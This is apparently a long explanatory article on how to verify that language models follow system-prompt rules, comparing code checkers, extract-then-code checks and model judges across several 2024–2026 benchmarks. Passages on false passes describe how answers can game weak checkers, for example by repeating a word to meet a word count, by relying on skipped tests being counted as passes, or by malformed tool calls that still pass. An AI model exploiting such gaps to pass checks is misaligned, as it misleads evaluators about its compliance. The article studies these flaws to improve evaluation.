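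Five of the eight errors came from one checker. The prompt required a bulleted list, but the program also checked for a minimum number of items, which was not in the prompt. In two other cases, the rule forbade first-person pronouns, and the program counted the Portuguese contraction "nos" ("in the") as the pronoun "us". In the last case, the program's list of connectives was incomplete.

The sample contains far more fails than a typical run, since the 18 models satisfied about 91% of constraints on average. If 17% of fails are wrong, those errors make up only about 1.5% of all verdicts, which fits Bonás and colleagues' estimate that corrections would raise most models' strict scores by one or two points. The errors are more noticeable to someone reading through the fails, because about one in six is wrong.

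Bonás and colleagues also conclude that their scores are lower bounds on true performance, because the annotator found no false passes. A sample of 53 can't support that, since it is compatible with up to about 5% of passes being wrong, and a rate of 2% would cancel out the false fails.

A mismatch between prompt and checker can remain in a widely used benchmark for years. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* ran a validity check on IFEval's original prompts two years after their release and found that many of the flagged prompts were flawed or ambiguous and needed correcting before the main experiments.

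Programs written by models need more review. For CCTU, Ye and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model from 2025, write the checkers. Graduate students then inspected the code until two in a row found nothing wrong, and revised it for 54 of the 200 tasks (27%). Each task has about seven types of constraint, so the share of individual checkers with faults was probably much lower, perhaps around 5%.

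One faulty checker was meant to test whether an answer used Markdown, but it passed only answers that had a heading, a list and emphasized text. Another was meant to test for JSON but also counted words. A separate checker already did that, so an answer of the wrong length would have lost two points for one mistake.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger models do better on a harder version of this job. A model receives the instructions and environment for an agent task and writes a program that should accept every valid solution and reject all others. The 222 tasks involve tool calls, changes to a simulated environment, or software fixes. The researchers ran the programs on a total of 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones, ordinary mistakes and attempts to fool the checker.

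The programs from all 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6-astra's programs had the best balance, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones.

These rates probably understate how well code can check whether models follow system prompts, because judging whether an agent has completed a whole task is much harder than checking a word limit. On tool-call tasks, which are closest to a single constraint, the programs accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on average, compared with 27.7% on tasks that changed an environment.

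Most of the false fails came from programs that rejected everything. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs rejected every solution they received, and these programs produced over 93% of the false fails. The other two thirds must therefore have wrongly rejected only a few percent of valid solutions.

Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 of GPT-6-astra's programs that had rejected valid solutions. Each program imposed a condition that the task didn't contain. In a banking task, the program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query for a customer's past disputes, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. In a retail task, the program used a list of keywords to identify three office items, but the list omitted headphones. Together the 16 programs wrongly rejected solutions 119 times. The researchers chose only programs that had failed, so these cases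 explain the errors but don't show how common each kind is.

### When a program accepts a bad one

Shallow checks cause false passes. Bonás and colleagues note that a model asked for an 80-word summary of a novel could meet the word count by writing the Portuguese word for "summary" 80 times. They therefore offer a combined score in which a model judge's coherence rating counts for a third. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave every model between 91% and 99%, so it may not detect much incoherence. *Jais 2* is stricter and gives zero to any answer that is incoherent, highly repetitive or in the wrong language, regardless of which explicit rules it satisfies.

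Established benchmarks can contain false passes too. While preparing VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues removed all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in a command line. In 35 of them, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, studied such errors by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately altered inputs to see which it mishandles. One of the programs checked tool calls written in JSON, a format that stores a tool's arguments as named fields. Ray started with a deliberately weak checker that only looked for the required fields, and then added tests one at a time:

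| Test added | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 (87.4%) |
| Tool name is correct | 374 (74.8%) |
| Argument values are correct | 187 (37.4%) |
| No extra fields | 124 (24.8%) |
| No field appears twice | 62 (12.4%) |
| Output is a single JSON object and nothing else | 0 (0%) |

The table shows that checking the argument values removed more false passes than any other step, so a checker for the shop's order lookup should confirm that the order number is correct as well as present.

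The final zero is much less informative, because all 500 calls were wrong and a program that rejected everything would also have scored zero. Ray also built the altered calls around the kinds of error that the added tests catch. As Ray says, the result holds only for the generated cases, and stricter checks may reject more valid answers.

Another of Ray's experiments shows that testing a checker only on wrong answers can be misleading. The existing validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it failed to parse any of them. A comparison of two checkers for mathematical answers is more useful because it included 40 correct answers. Both accepted all 40, but one also accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, while the other accepted none.

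### Finding the faults before scoring

The obvious precaution is to test each checker on answers whose correct verdict is known. The agents in VerifierBench could do this while writing their programs, but the errors remained. For eight of the 16 programs that Yin and colleagues examined, the agent had tested only solutions that the unjustified condition allowed. For the other eight, the agent submitted the program without ever seeing a valid solution pass.

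More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped the first group. Suppose a checker for the shop's rule E, which requires numbered steps, looks for "1." at the start of a line. An author who always writes "1." could test it a hundred times without discovering that it rejects "1)" and "Step 1". Yin and colleagues recommend varying whatever the rule leaves open and separately breaking each condition it imposes, though they haven't measured how much this helps.

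Testing a checker on even one good answer written by someone other than its author should catch many programs that reject everything. An operator can have a person write a reply that follows all the rules in a few minutes. When every tested model fails the same constraint on every prompt, the checker is the first thing to inspect.

Fuzzing catches false passes, and it can be fast. In 98 of 100 trials with Ray's weak JSON checker, a search using only the checker's verdicts needed at most two attempts to find a wrong call that passed. A gap like this in a checker does more damage if a model is later trained on the verdicts. But an evaluator who fuzzes only with wrong answers will be tempted to make the checker too strict, so the test answers should also include valid ones in unusual forms.

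The third remedy uses labelled errors to rewrite the checker. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with answers that already have correct verdicts and has a model write several small sets of Python functions. The system picks a promising set and collects examples of answers that the set wrongly passed or failed. One model call diagnoses the errors, and another edits the functions. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the set whose verdicts best match the labels.

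On IFBench, the results depended heavily on which model wrote the code. The researchers measured agreement with the labels by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that both false passes and false fails lower. Refinement raised the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions from 29.4 to 81.5, but GPT-5.4's rose only from 28.5 to 42.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 39.5 to 59.1.

These scores may be too high, because they come from the same labelled answers that guided the edits. The gains did carry over to another model's answers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's functions scored 79.5, although the prompts were the same. But Pezeshkpour and Hruschka set a difficult task, because one set of at most six functions had to judge answers across the whole benchmark, whereas IFBench itself has a separate function for each constraint type. Refining a checker for one known rule should be easier, but they didn't test that.

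### Rules that stay out of reach

All of these remedies require a feature of the text that a program can detect and that separates good answers from bad ones. For the shop's rule C, "be warm and never blame the customer", people might agree on the verdicts without being able to write down such a feature. A program could search for "your fault", but it would miss "this usually happens when people skip the instructions". Adding that phrase to the list would catch only one more of an unlimited number of sentences that blame the customer.

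For this reason Bonás and colleagues left out instructions such as "use formal register" and "avoid clichés". Any list of clichés would be incomplete, and a model could pass by using a cliché that wasn't listed. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints people really use are not easy to verify, and that some of their own may seem contrived as a result. A high score on IFBench is therefore weak evidence that a model will obey rules about tone or promises.

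Code can sometimes judge things that seem to depend on meaning, such as whether a document is relevant to a search. The programs in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* do this with word matching, standard language-processing tools and statistics about the documents. On three collections of search results, they agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. But the main use of relevance labels is to rank search systems, and errors on single documents can average out over a ranking. That averaging doesn't help an operator who wants to know whether a particular reply blamed a customer.

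Code can't check some rules simply because it can't find the text they apply to. The shop's rule B limits the opening summary to 25 words, and counting words is as easy here as it is for rule A's limit of 120. But if the summary has no heading or other marker, a program can't determine where it ends.

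## The case for extracting a passage first and then running code

A language model can usually tell where an opening summary ends, even without a heading, but it is less reliable at counting the words. An extraction-then-code check therefore uses a model, here called the extractor, to find the passage and a program to do the counting. The method suits the many rules that set an exact limit on only part of an answer, such as Qi and colleagues' example of an abstract that must have at least 100 words.

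Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, write the method as two equations. The extractor *M*<sub>ext</sub> receives the instruction *I*, the answer *o* and a yes/no question *q* about one constraint, and returns a segment *e*. A rule *R<sub>q</sub>*, written for that question, then gives the verdict *r<sub>q</sub>*, which is 1 or 0:

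$$e=M_{\mathrm{ext}}(I,q,o)\qquad\qquad r_q=R_q(e)$$

In tests by Wen and colleagues, extracting a passage and then running code on it agreed with human annotators 95.4% of the time on questions that a rule could settle. When the model that extracted the passages, a 2023 version of GPT-4, judged the answers itself, it agreed 82.0% of the time. Only 17% of the questions were of this kind, so agreement over all questions rose only from 85.6% to 87.8%. These results are the most direct evidence for the method, although newer judges may count better. Wen and colleagues also didn't run the rules on whole answers, so their figures don't separate the benefit of extraction from the benefit of code.

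### Rule B, step by step

The shop's rule B requires a reply to open with a summary of at most 25 words. Suppose the assistant writes:

> Your parcel is at the Leeds depot and should reach you on Thursday. If it doesn't, we'll send a replacement. To follow its progress, open your account and choose Orders. [T-4821]

The check then runs as follows:

1. The extractor receives the reply and an instruction to copy the opening summary word for word, to return a list if it finds several, and to return `None` if it finds none.
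2. It returns the first two sentences.
3. A program splits the copy at spaces and counts 20 words.
4. The limit is 25, so the reply passes.

The AgentIF Team's published data format keeps the two steps separate, with a prompt for the model followed by code. An evaluator who saves the copied passage can therefore see which step went wrong. If a model judge gets rule B wrong, the evaluator can't tell from its "no" whether it misjudged where the summary ends or miscounted the words.

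Extracting a passage first requires a model call for every answer, and verdicts may change between runs if the extractor marks the passage's boundaries differently. The calls are cheap, though. Qi and colleagues put the cost of a whole round of AgentIF, including all the model judging, at about $20.

### How the copy can go wrong

The program sees only what the extractor returns, so it will count the wrong text just as exactly as the right text.

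| Failure | Example under rule B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage, too long | The extractor also copies the sentence about the account, which makes 30 words | False fail |
| Wrong passage, too short | The summary has 31 words in two sentences, and the extractor copies only the first | False pass |
| Several passages | The reply opens with one summary and closes with another, and the extractor returns both | Depends on whether the program counts them together or separately |
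| Nothing found | The extractor returns `None` | Pass, fail or crash, depending on the program |
| Text altered in copying | The extractor shortens "we will" to "we'll", and 26 words become 25 | False pass |

*SHAM-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models mark unsupported statements in a text, suggests how large boundary errors can be. When prompted models marked too much, they exceeded the human selection by 23 words on average, and when they marked too little, they fell 31 words short. Errors that large would make a 25-word limit meaningless. An opening summary should have clearer edges than an unsupported statement, but in the sample reply one extra sentence is enough to turn a pass into a fail.

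The wording of the extraction prompt can change how much text a model copies. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, asked models to copy the passages of research papers that answered a search query. When the prompt encouraged broader selections, the share of human-marked words that Mistral Small copied rose from 56% to 73%, but the share of its copied words that people had marked fell from 40% to 34%. An evaluator should therefore test the extraction prompt on a few answers whose passages a person has already marked.

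Altered text is the easiest of these failures to catch, because a program can search for the copied passage in the original reply, ignoring differences in spacing and quotation marks. The search also shows where the passage appears, so it would catch an extractor that copied the closing summary when the rule was about the opening. Alternatively, the sentences can be numbered and the extractor can return only the numbers, so that it cannot alter the text.

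If there are several passages, the rule determines which ones must pass. Rule B concerns only the first summary, whereas "keep each step under 20 words" requires every passage to pass. AgentIF's extraction prompt specifies a list in such cases, but its prompt for writing the program describes the input as a single string. If the program receives the list as text, a simple word count will give the total for all the passages.

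### When the extractor finds nothing

For rule B, `None` can mean that the reply has no summary, which breaks the rule, or that the extractor missed one. Under a different rule, such as "keep any summary under 25 words", a reply without a summary complies.

A program that doesn't provide for this case can give an absurd verdict. If the extractor returns the word "None" as text, the program counts one word and passes a reply that has no summary at all. If the program receives Python's empty value instead, it crashes when it tries to split it. A safer version keeps problems with the copy separate from verdicts on the reply:

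```python
def check_summary(reply, passage):
    if passage is None or passage.strip() in ("", "None"):
        return "nothing found"
    if passage not in reply:
        return "bad copy"
    return "pass" if len(passage.split()) <= 25 else "fail"
```

When the extraction returns "nothing found", a person or a second model can check whether the reply opens with a summary. If it doesn't, the reply fails rule B. If it does, the extraction was at fault, and the evaluator should repeat it and not count the failure against the model under test.

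*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured data from documents, makes a similar distinction between omission, where the extractor misses a value that exists, and hallucination, where it supplies a value that the source doesn't contain. For rule B, the more dangerous error is supplying a passage when the extractor should return `None`. The extractor might copy the first sentence of a reply that has no summary, and the reply would pass if that sentence is short.

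Recski and colleagues found that models often return text when they should return nothing. Of their 100 pairs of query and text, 53 contained no relevant passage, but Mistral Small with the broader prompt returned nothing for only 35, so it must have copied irrelevant text in at least 18 cases. A much smaller model that they trained for the task returned nothing for 60. Relevance to a query is harder to judge than the presence of a summary, so this error should be less common for rule B.

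Some evaluators avoid the extractor by having the tested model mark the passage itself, as Vasileva did with answer tags. If a response contains several pairs of tags, the programs read the last pair, in case the model revised its answer. Twelve of the 15 models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro used them 73% of the time and Kimi K2.6 67%. These two models also had the lowest constraint success rates, perhaps partly because of stray reasoning in their untagged responses.

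An operator could require the label "Summary:" in every reply so that a program could find the passage on its own. But if an evaluator adds that requirement only for the test, the model is being tested on a different system prompt from the operator's.

### Tool calls

AgentIF scores a single text answer, so the tool calls it checks are part of that text. The extractor copies the call out as JSON, and a program tests its name and arguments. For the shop, the copy might be:

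```json
{"name": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_number": "58213"}}
```

The program can confirm that `lookup_order` is a permitted tool and that the order number is present and is a string of five digits. Here too, the extractor must copy the text exactly. If the assistant left out a closing bracket and the extractor restores it, the program will pass a call that the shop's software would have rejected.

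To learn how models break tool rules, Qi and colleagues took 50 tool errors from each of four models (o1-mini, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) and sorted them by hand. They found four kinds of error: calling a forbidden tool, omitting a required one, getting a tool's name wrong, and passing wrong arguments. The first two were the most common. The reasoning models were more likely to omit a required tool, which Qi and colleagues suggest may be because these models rely more on their internal knowledge.

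Checks for forbidden or required tools test whether a call exists, so how the code handles `None` determines the verdict. If the extractor overlooks a call, the check gives a false pass when the tool was forbidden and a false fail when it was required.

The tool scores fall in an oddly narrow range. In 2025 the 15 models satisfied between 39.8% and 45.7% of tool constraints, while their scores on formatting constraints ranged from 42.0% to 66.1%. Mistral 7B, a small model, had the lowest tool score, only six points below the best. The tool rules may have been about equally hard for all the models, but verifiers that often reject good calls would produce the same pattern.

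When software runs the agent's calls, it can log each one with its name, arguments and position in the sequence. A program can then read the log directly, so no model is needed to extract the calls. In CCTU, Ye and colleagues also use their log to check required arguments and argument types. None of the nine models they tested in early 2026 completed more than 20% of the tasks while obeying every constraint.

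A log can establish what an agent did, but the agent's messages still need interpreting. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Its software logs every message, tool call and customer confirmation. Programs check the order of events, the agent's permissions, and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. A model judge checks the messages for wording problems, such as misleading promises.

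In one task, a customer disputes a payment and the bank requires written confirmation. The agent must tell the customer about this requirement before asking for approval of the draft dispute. The log records the notice if the agent issues it through a tool, but if the agent only writes it in a message, a verifier has to read the conversation to find it.

Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also passed the process checks. Checking only the final records would therefore have meant accepting 55.5% of all runs despite a failed process check. Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes, since one negative finding from the judge fails the whole run.

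### Showing a judge only the relevant section

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on how much a verifier improves when it is given less text. Its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, has 784 tasks that each require a document on a given topic. Most tasks include an outline and attach each constraint to one section. For example, an article on the Ice Hockey World Championships must have a history section in German that uses the word "tournament" at least three times.

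Because the outline fixes the headings, a parser can find each section without a model. Programs then check the section's language, letter case, emoji and word counts. A model judge, Gemma-4-31B, checks the required content, tables, lists and code samples. It receives only the relevant text and scores it from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as a pass.

To test this arrangement, Goldstein and colleagues had people label 305 pairs of a constraint and a response. The response satisfied the constraint in 227 pairs and didn't in the other 78. Some judges received the full task and the whole document, while others received a short request for one section and only the text that the constraint governs.

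| Judge | Text shown | Accepted, out of 305 | False passes, out of 78 | False fails, out of 227 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 279 | 74 | 22 | 0.444 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 292 | 68 | 3 | 0.541 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant part | 160 | 29 | 96 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-8B | Relevant part | 238 | 50 | 39 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3-32B | Relevant part | 185 | 30 | 72 | 0.619 |
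| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant part | 266 | 45 | 6 | 0.730 |

Macro-F1 gives the 78 bad responses as much weight as the 227 good ones. If *TP* is the number of good responses accepted, *TN* the number of bad ones rejected, *FP* the false passes and *FN* the false fails, then

$$\text{macro-}F_1=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}+\frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

On this measure, every judge that saw only the relevant part did better than every judge that saw the whole document. The whole-document judges accepted nearly everything, so they were almost useless for finding violations.

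The ranking changes if an evaluator counts correct verdicts. A judge that accepted all 305 responses would be right 74% of the time. Gemma was right 83% of the time when it saw only the relevant part and 77% when it saw the whole document, but the other three judges were right only 59% to 71% of the time with the relevant part. Qwen2.5-32B caught many more violations with the relevant part than with the whole document, but it also rejected 96 good responses. Even Gemma accepted 45 of the 78 bad responses when it saw only the relevant part.

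These numbers depend partly on the set-up. Goldstein and colleagues balanced the sample partly on the verdicts of Qwen2.5-32B with the narrower view, so it probably contains more of that judge's false fails than ordinary use would produce. The human annotators also saw only the extracted part, so their labels would not show whether the parser had extracted the wrong text. And the judges with the narrower view received a shorter request as well as a shorter text, so either change could have helped.

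This experiment tests a judge on a section whose location was already known, so it doesn't show how well a program would work on a passage that a model had to find. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that judges given a whole document mostly fail at locating the relevant passage. If they are right, an extractor could fail at the same step. But its task is easier than the judge's because it only has to find the passage, and a person can inspect what it returns.

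Loose boundaries also matter less for a judge than for a word count. When Goldstein and colleagues gave the judge the whole surrounding section instead of just the table or list, its macro-F1 changed by at most a point. For rule B, one extra sentence in the extracted passage can reverse the verdict.

### Scores with and without sections

LIFT-Bench also contains tasks without an outline, in which every constraint applies to the whole document. Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models, and these are the average scores of nine:

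| Model | With sections | Without sections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.8-A95B | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The scores are weighted averages of the individual verdicts, so they are closer to a CSR than to an ISR. On tasks with sections, following the outline counts for 10% of the score and the other constraints for 90%. The highest scores may be somewhat inflated, since Gemma accepted many bad responses in the judge study.

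When constraints applied to sections, the strongest models scored almost as well with many constraints as with few. On short documents, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 0.97 on the tasks with the fewest constraints per section to 0.93 on those with the most. The score of GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, fell from 0.71 to 0.47.

The other eight models in the table did much worse on tasks without sections, even though those tasks have far fewer constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with at most ten constraints, every model except Qwen3.8-A95B still scored significantly lower without sections. Judges accept more when they see a whole document, which would raise the scores, so lenient judging can't explain the drop.

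Part of the difficulty may come from the rules themselves, since using a word three to six times is harder to manage over a whole document than in one section. The prompts also differ in format, because tasks with sections list each section's rules as bullets, while tasks without them put all the rules together in prose. Goldstein and colleagues made a bulleted version of the prompts without sections but left it out of the released benchmark, so we can't yet tell how much of the drop comes from the scope of the rules and how much from their format.

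## The case for a model judge

Extracting a passage doesn't help with the shop's rule C, "be warm and never blame the customer", because a program still can't test the passage for warmth or blame. This requires understanding the sentences, and with thousands of replies to check, a second language model is usually the only judge an operator can afford.

Many other rules, such as "Answer the question the customer asked" and "include everything needed for a return", also depend on qualities that no simple program can test, in this case relevance and completeness. A judge can also apply a rule as the operator meant it. If its instructions specify that rule D's form link only has to come before other refund advice, it will pass the reply that the code check failed for opening with a sentence of sympathy. The judge's questions are also easier to read than code. An operator who has never written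 a program can understand what "Does the reply avoid blaming the customer?" tests and can change its wording.

Surge AI, a company that supplies expert-written prompts and criteria to AI developers, argues that easily checked rules poorly represent what people ask for at work. Real instructions depend on each other, apply only in some circumstances, and sometimes go unstated. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which presents a benchmark built on this view, argues that expert-written criteria have better construct validity than program checks, meaning that their scores better reflect the ability people care about.

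### Criteria written as questions

The usual method is to write a list of yes/no questions for each prompt and have a model answer them. InFoBench, a 2024 benchmark, did this for 500 prompts with an average of 4.5 requirements each. Its score is the share of requirements the judge finds satisfied, much like a CSR.

Later lists of criteria are longer, and experts write them. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,645 conversations, 507 of which test whether a model follows its system prompt. Those 507 have an average of 9.8 criteria and 11 turns. The expert who writes a prompt also writes its criteria, so they are less likely to misstate what the expert wanted. Other people then review the criteria.

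In one example, a user asks for hikes in the Ozarks. The seven criteria include whether the answer recommends five to eight hikes, whether it orders them from shortest to longest, and whether each trail name is in bold, italics and underlining. The sample answer passes six criteria but fails the one on trail names, because it uses only bold. AdvancedIF counts an answer as correct only if it satisfies every criterion, so this one would get no credit.

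OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion separately. In 2025, GPT-5 passed about 73% of the system-prompt conversations, Gemini 3 Pro 67% and Claude 4 Sonnet 54%. Compliance in ordinary use was probably higher, because He and colleagues kept only prompts that a model had already failed.

They also compared judges with human verdicts. The F1 score for agreement was 0.723 for o3-mini and only 0.515 for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from 2025. Fine-tuning Maverick on human verdicts raised its score to 0.728. An F1 score doesn't separate false passes from false fails, but the range shows that agreement with humans depends heavily on the choice of judge.

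ComplexConstraints, Surge AI's benchmark, has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per prompt. In one prompt, four members of a film crew have tested positive for COVID, and the model must write a memo, a contact list, a new shooting schedule and a letter to the bond company. This prompt's 33 criteria include keeping the four members' names out of the memo, which a program could check, and keeping the memo's tone calm, which needs a judge.

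Surge AI reports that the best models score under 40%. This is probably the share of prompts with every criterion satisfied, since a small model passed 57.9% of individual criteria on a similar set. If so, a response fails when the judge wrongly fails it on even one criterion, and with 21 criteria there are many chances for that to happen. Surge AI's announcement gives no figure for how often its judge agrees with people, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall is due to the models' mistakes rather than the judge's.

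Some of these criteria, like some in PromptEvals, go beyond the written rules. For example, a restaurant manager who asks for a staff schedule shouldn't have to add that employees whose religion forbids pork can't prepare it. An operator who borrows the method should report such criteria separately from those in the system prompt.

### How the question changes the verdict

A judge answers the question it receives, which may differ from the operator's rule. Suppose the shop's assistant writes:

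> Sorry your parcel went astray! This usually happens when the flat number is missing from the address. We've sent a replacement, and it should arrive on Friday.

Each of these questions is a reasonable version of part of rule C, but a careful reader would probably reach different verdicts:

| Question or scale | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Does the reply openly blame the customer? | No, so it passes |
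| Does the reply suggest that the customer caused the problem? | Yes, so it fails |
| Is the tone of the reply warm? | Yes, so it passes |
| Is every sentence of the reply warm? | No, so it fails |
| How warm is the reply from 0 to 10, if 5 is neutral and also the pass mark? | It passes, and so would a reply that is merely neutral |

The scale in the last row comes from *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its judge scores tone and similar qualities from 0 to 10, and a score of 5, labelled "neutral", counts as compliance. The pass mark should be higher for a rule that asks for warmth.

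The judge also needs the conversation. If the customer had written "I think I forgot my flat number", the second sentence of the reply would only confirm what the customer already knew. Without that message, that sentence looks like blame.

If an evaluator puts both halves of rule C into one question, a reply that is warm but blames the customer meets only half of the rule. A judge limited to yes or no must then count that as a pass or a fail.

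### MCJudgeBench

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests how judges handle such cases. It has 141 instructions from InFoBench and a similar benchmark, with 653 constraints in total. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the answers, because stronger models would have made too few mistakes. People then labelled each constraint as satisfied ("yes"), partly satisfied ("partial") or broken ("no"). Three annotators labelled a tenth of the instructions independently and agreed closely.

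The judges received the instruction, the answer and the full list of constraints, and gave each constraint one of the three labels. Lee and colleagues then tested their stability in three ways:

- They ran each judge five times at a setting that makes its output vary, and counted the constraints whose label changed at least once.
- They changed the layout of the judge's prompt, by reordering the constraints, formatting them differently or moving the sections of the prompt.
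- They paraphrased or rearranged the answer in ways that left the correct labels unchanged. People checked 282 such variants and kept 201.

The last row of this table is a calculation for an imaginary judge that always answers "yes".

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed in five runs | Changed with prompt layout | Changed with answer's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% |
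| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 0.821 | 0.607 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 0.836 | 0.569 | 14.8% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
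| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Always "yes" | None | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

People labelled 555 of the 653 constraints "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". A judge that always answered "yes" would match 85.0% of these labels without finding any violations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge, got about 560 labels right, only about five more than that judge would. Eight of the eleven set-ups did worse than always answering "yes".

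Macro-F1, which Goldstein and colleagues also used, is more informative because it gives every label equal weight. Here it is the average of the F1 scores for "yes", "partial" and "no".

Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.919 for that label and 0 for the other two, so the macro-F1 is 0.306. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had a macro-F1 of 0.637, although its accuracy was below 85%. Claude is the better judge for an operator who wants to find violations.

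Macro-F1 also has drawbacks. It gives the 33 "partial" constraints a third of the weight, and it penalizes a judge for labelling a plain violation "partial", even though an operator who treats both as failures would get the right verdict. Judges would probably score somewhat higher on yes/no verdicts.

The judges were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. Most of them labelled half-satisfied constraints "yes" more often than "partial". But GPT-5.2 without reasoning got only about 506 labels right, so it must have given a label other than "yes" to at least 49 constraints that people considered satisfied. Making a judge stricter would therefore correct some labels and make others wrong.

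Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models that Lee and colleagues tested both with and without it, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on every measure, while the other three models became less stable over repeated runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, changed its label on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and on 14.1% with it.

Small disagreements between runs add up when a prompt has many constraints. Any two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning disagreed on 2.5% of constraints. If these disagreements are independent, two runs will disagree on at least one constraint in about 26% of prompts with twelve constraints. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the figures are 7.4% and 60%.

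An evaluator can reduce this variation by lowering the judge's randomness, but a repeatable verdict can still be arbitrary. Verdicts changed in the layout and answer tests even though both used the most deterministic setting. When a new layout changed whether a verdict was correct, it made wrong verdicts right about as often as it made right ones wrong. A CSR averaged over many prompts may therefore hardly change, even if the verdict on a particular reply depends on the order in which the evaluator listed the rules.

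### Judging answers to system prompts

MCJudgeBench's instructions average only about 100 words, and all the answers come from one small model. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an operator's situation. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models, and many items include a conversation history. In 247 items, the model must follow a system prompt; 100 of these come from SysBench and seven from AgentIF. If a constraint already had a script to check it, the script produced the label. People labelled the rest.

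This table gives the results for the system-prompt items. The first F1 score measures how well a judge recognizes satisfied constraints, and the second how well it recognizes broken ones. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 0 on the second.

| Judge | F1 on satisfied constraints | F1 on broken constraints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.917 | 0.739 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.904 | 0.662 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.886 | 0.630 |
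| GPT-5 mini | 0.882 | 0.614 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.869 | 0.595 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.864 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.875 | 0.513 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.842 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.827 | 0.413 |

The people in the first row, who did not help set the labels, scored only 0.739 on broken constraints. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.077 lower, a smaller gap than the 0.261 between those people and a perfect score. Much of what looks like judge error may therefore be real uncertainty about whether an answer breaks a rule. This is one of the better arguments for model judges, because an operator's realistic alternative for checking a rule about tone is a person, who will also make mistakes.

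The results by type of constraint are less favourable to model judges. Judges did relatively well on numbers and formats, which code can often check. They did worst, and were furthest behind people, on style and on "situation", which covers rules such as staying in a given role. Rule C is a style constraint. Wen, Niu and colleagues suggest that a yes/no verdict may be too coarse for such rules.

Judging also became harder when stronger models wrote the answers, probably because their mistakes are less obvious. A judge's error rate may therefore be higher on a current model's answers than on a weak model's. Newer models than those in the table are available, and they may offset this if they are better judges.

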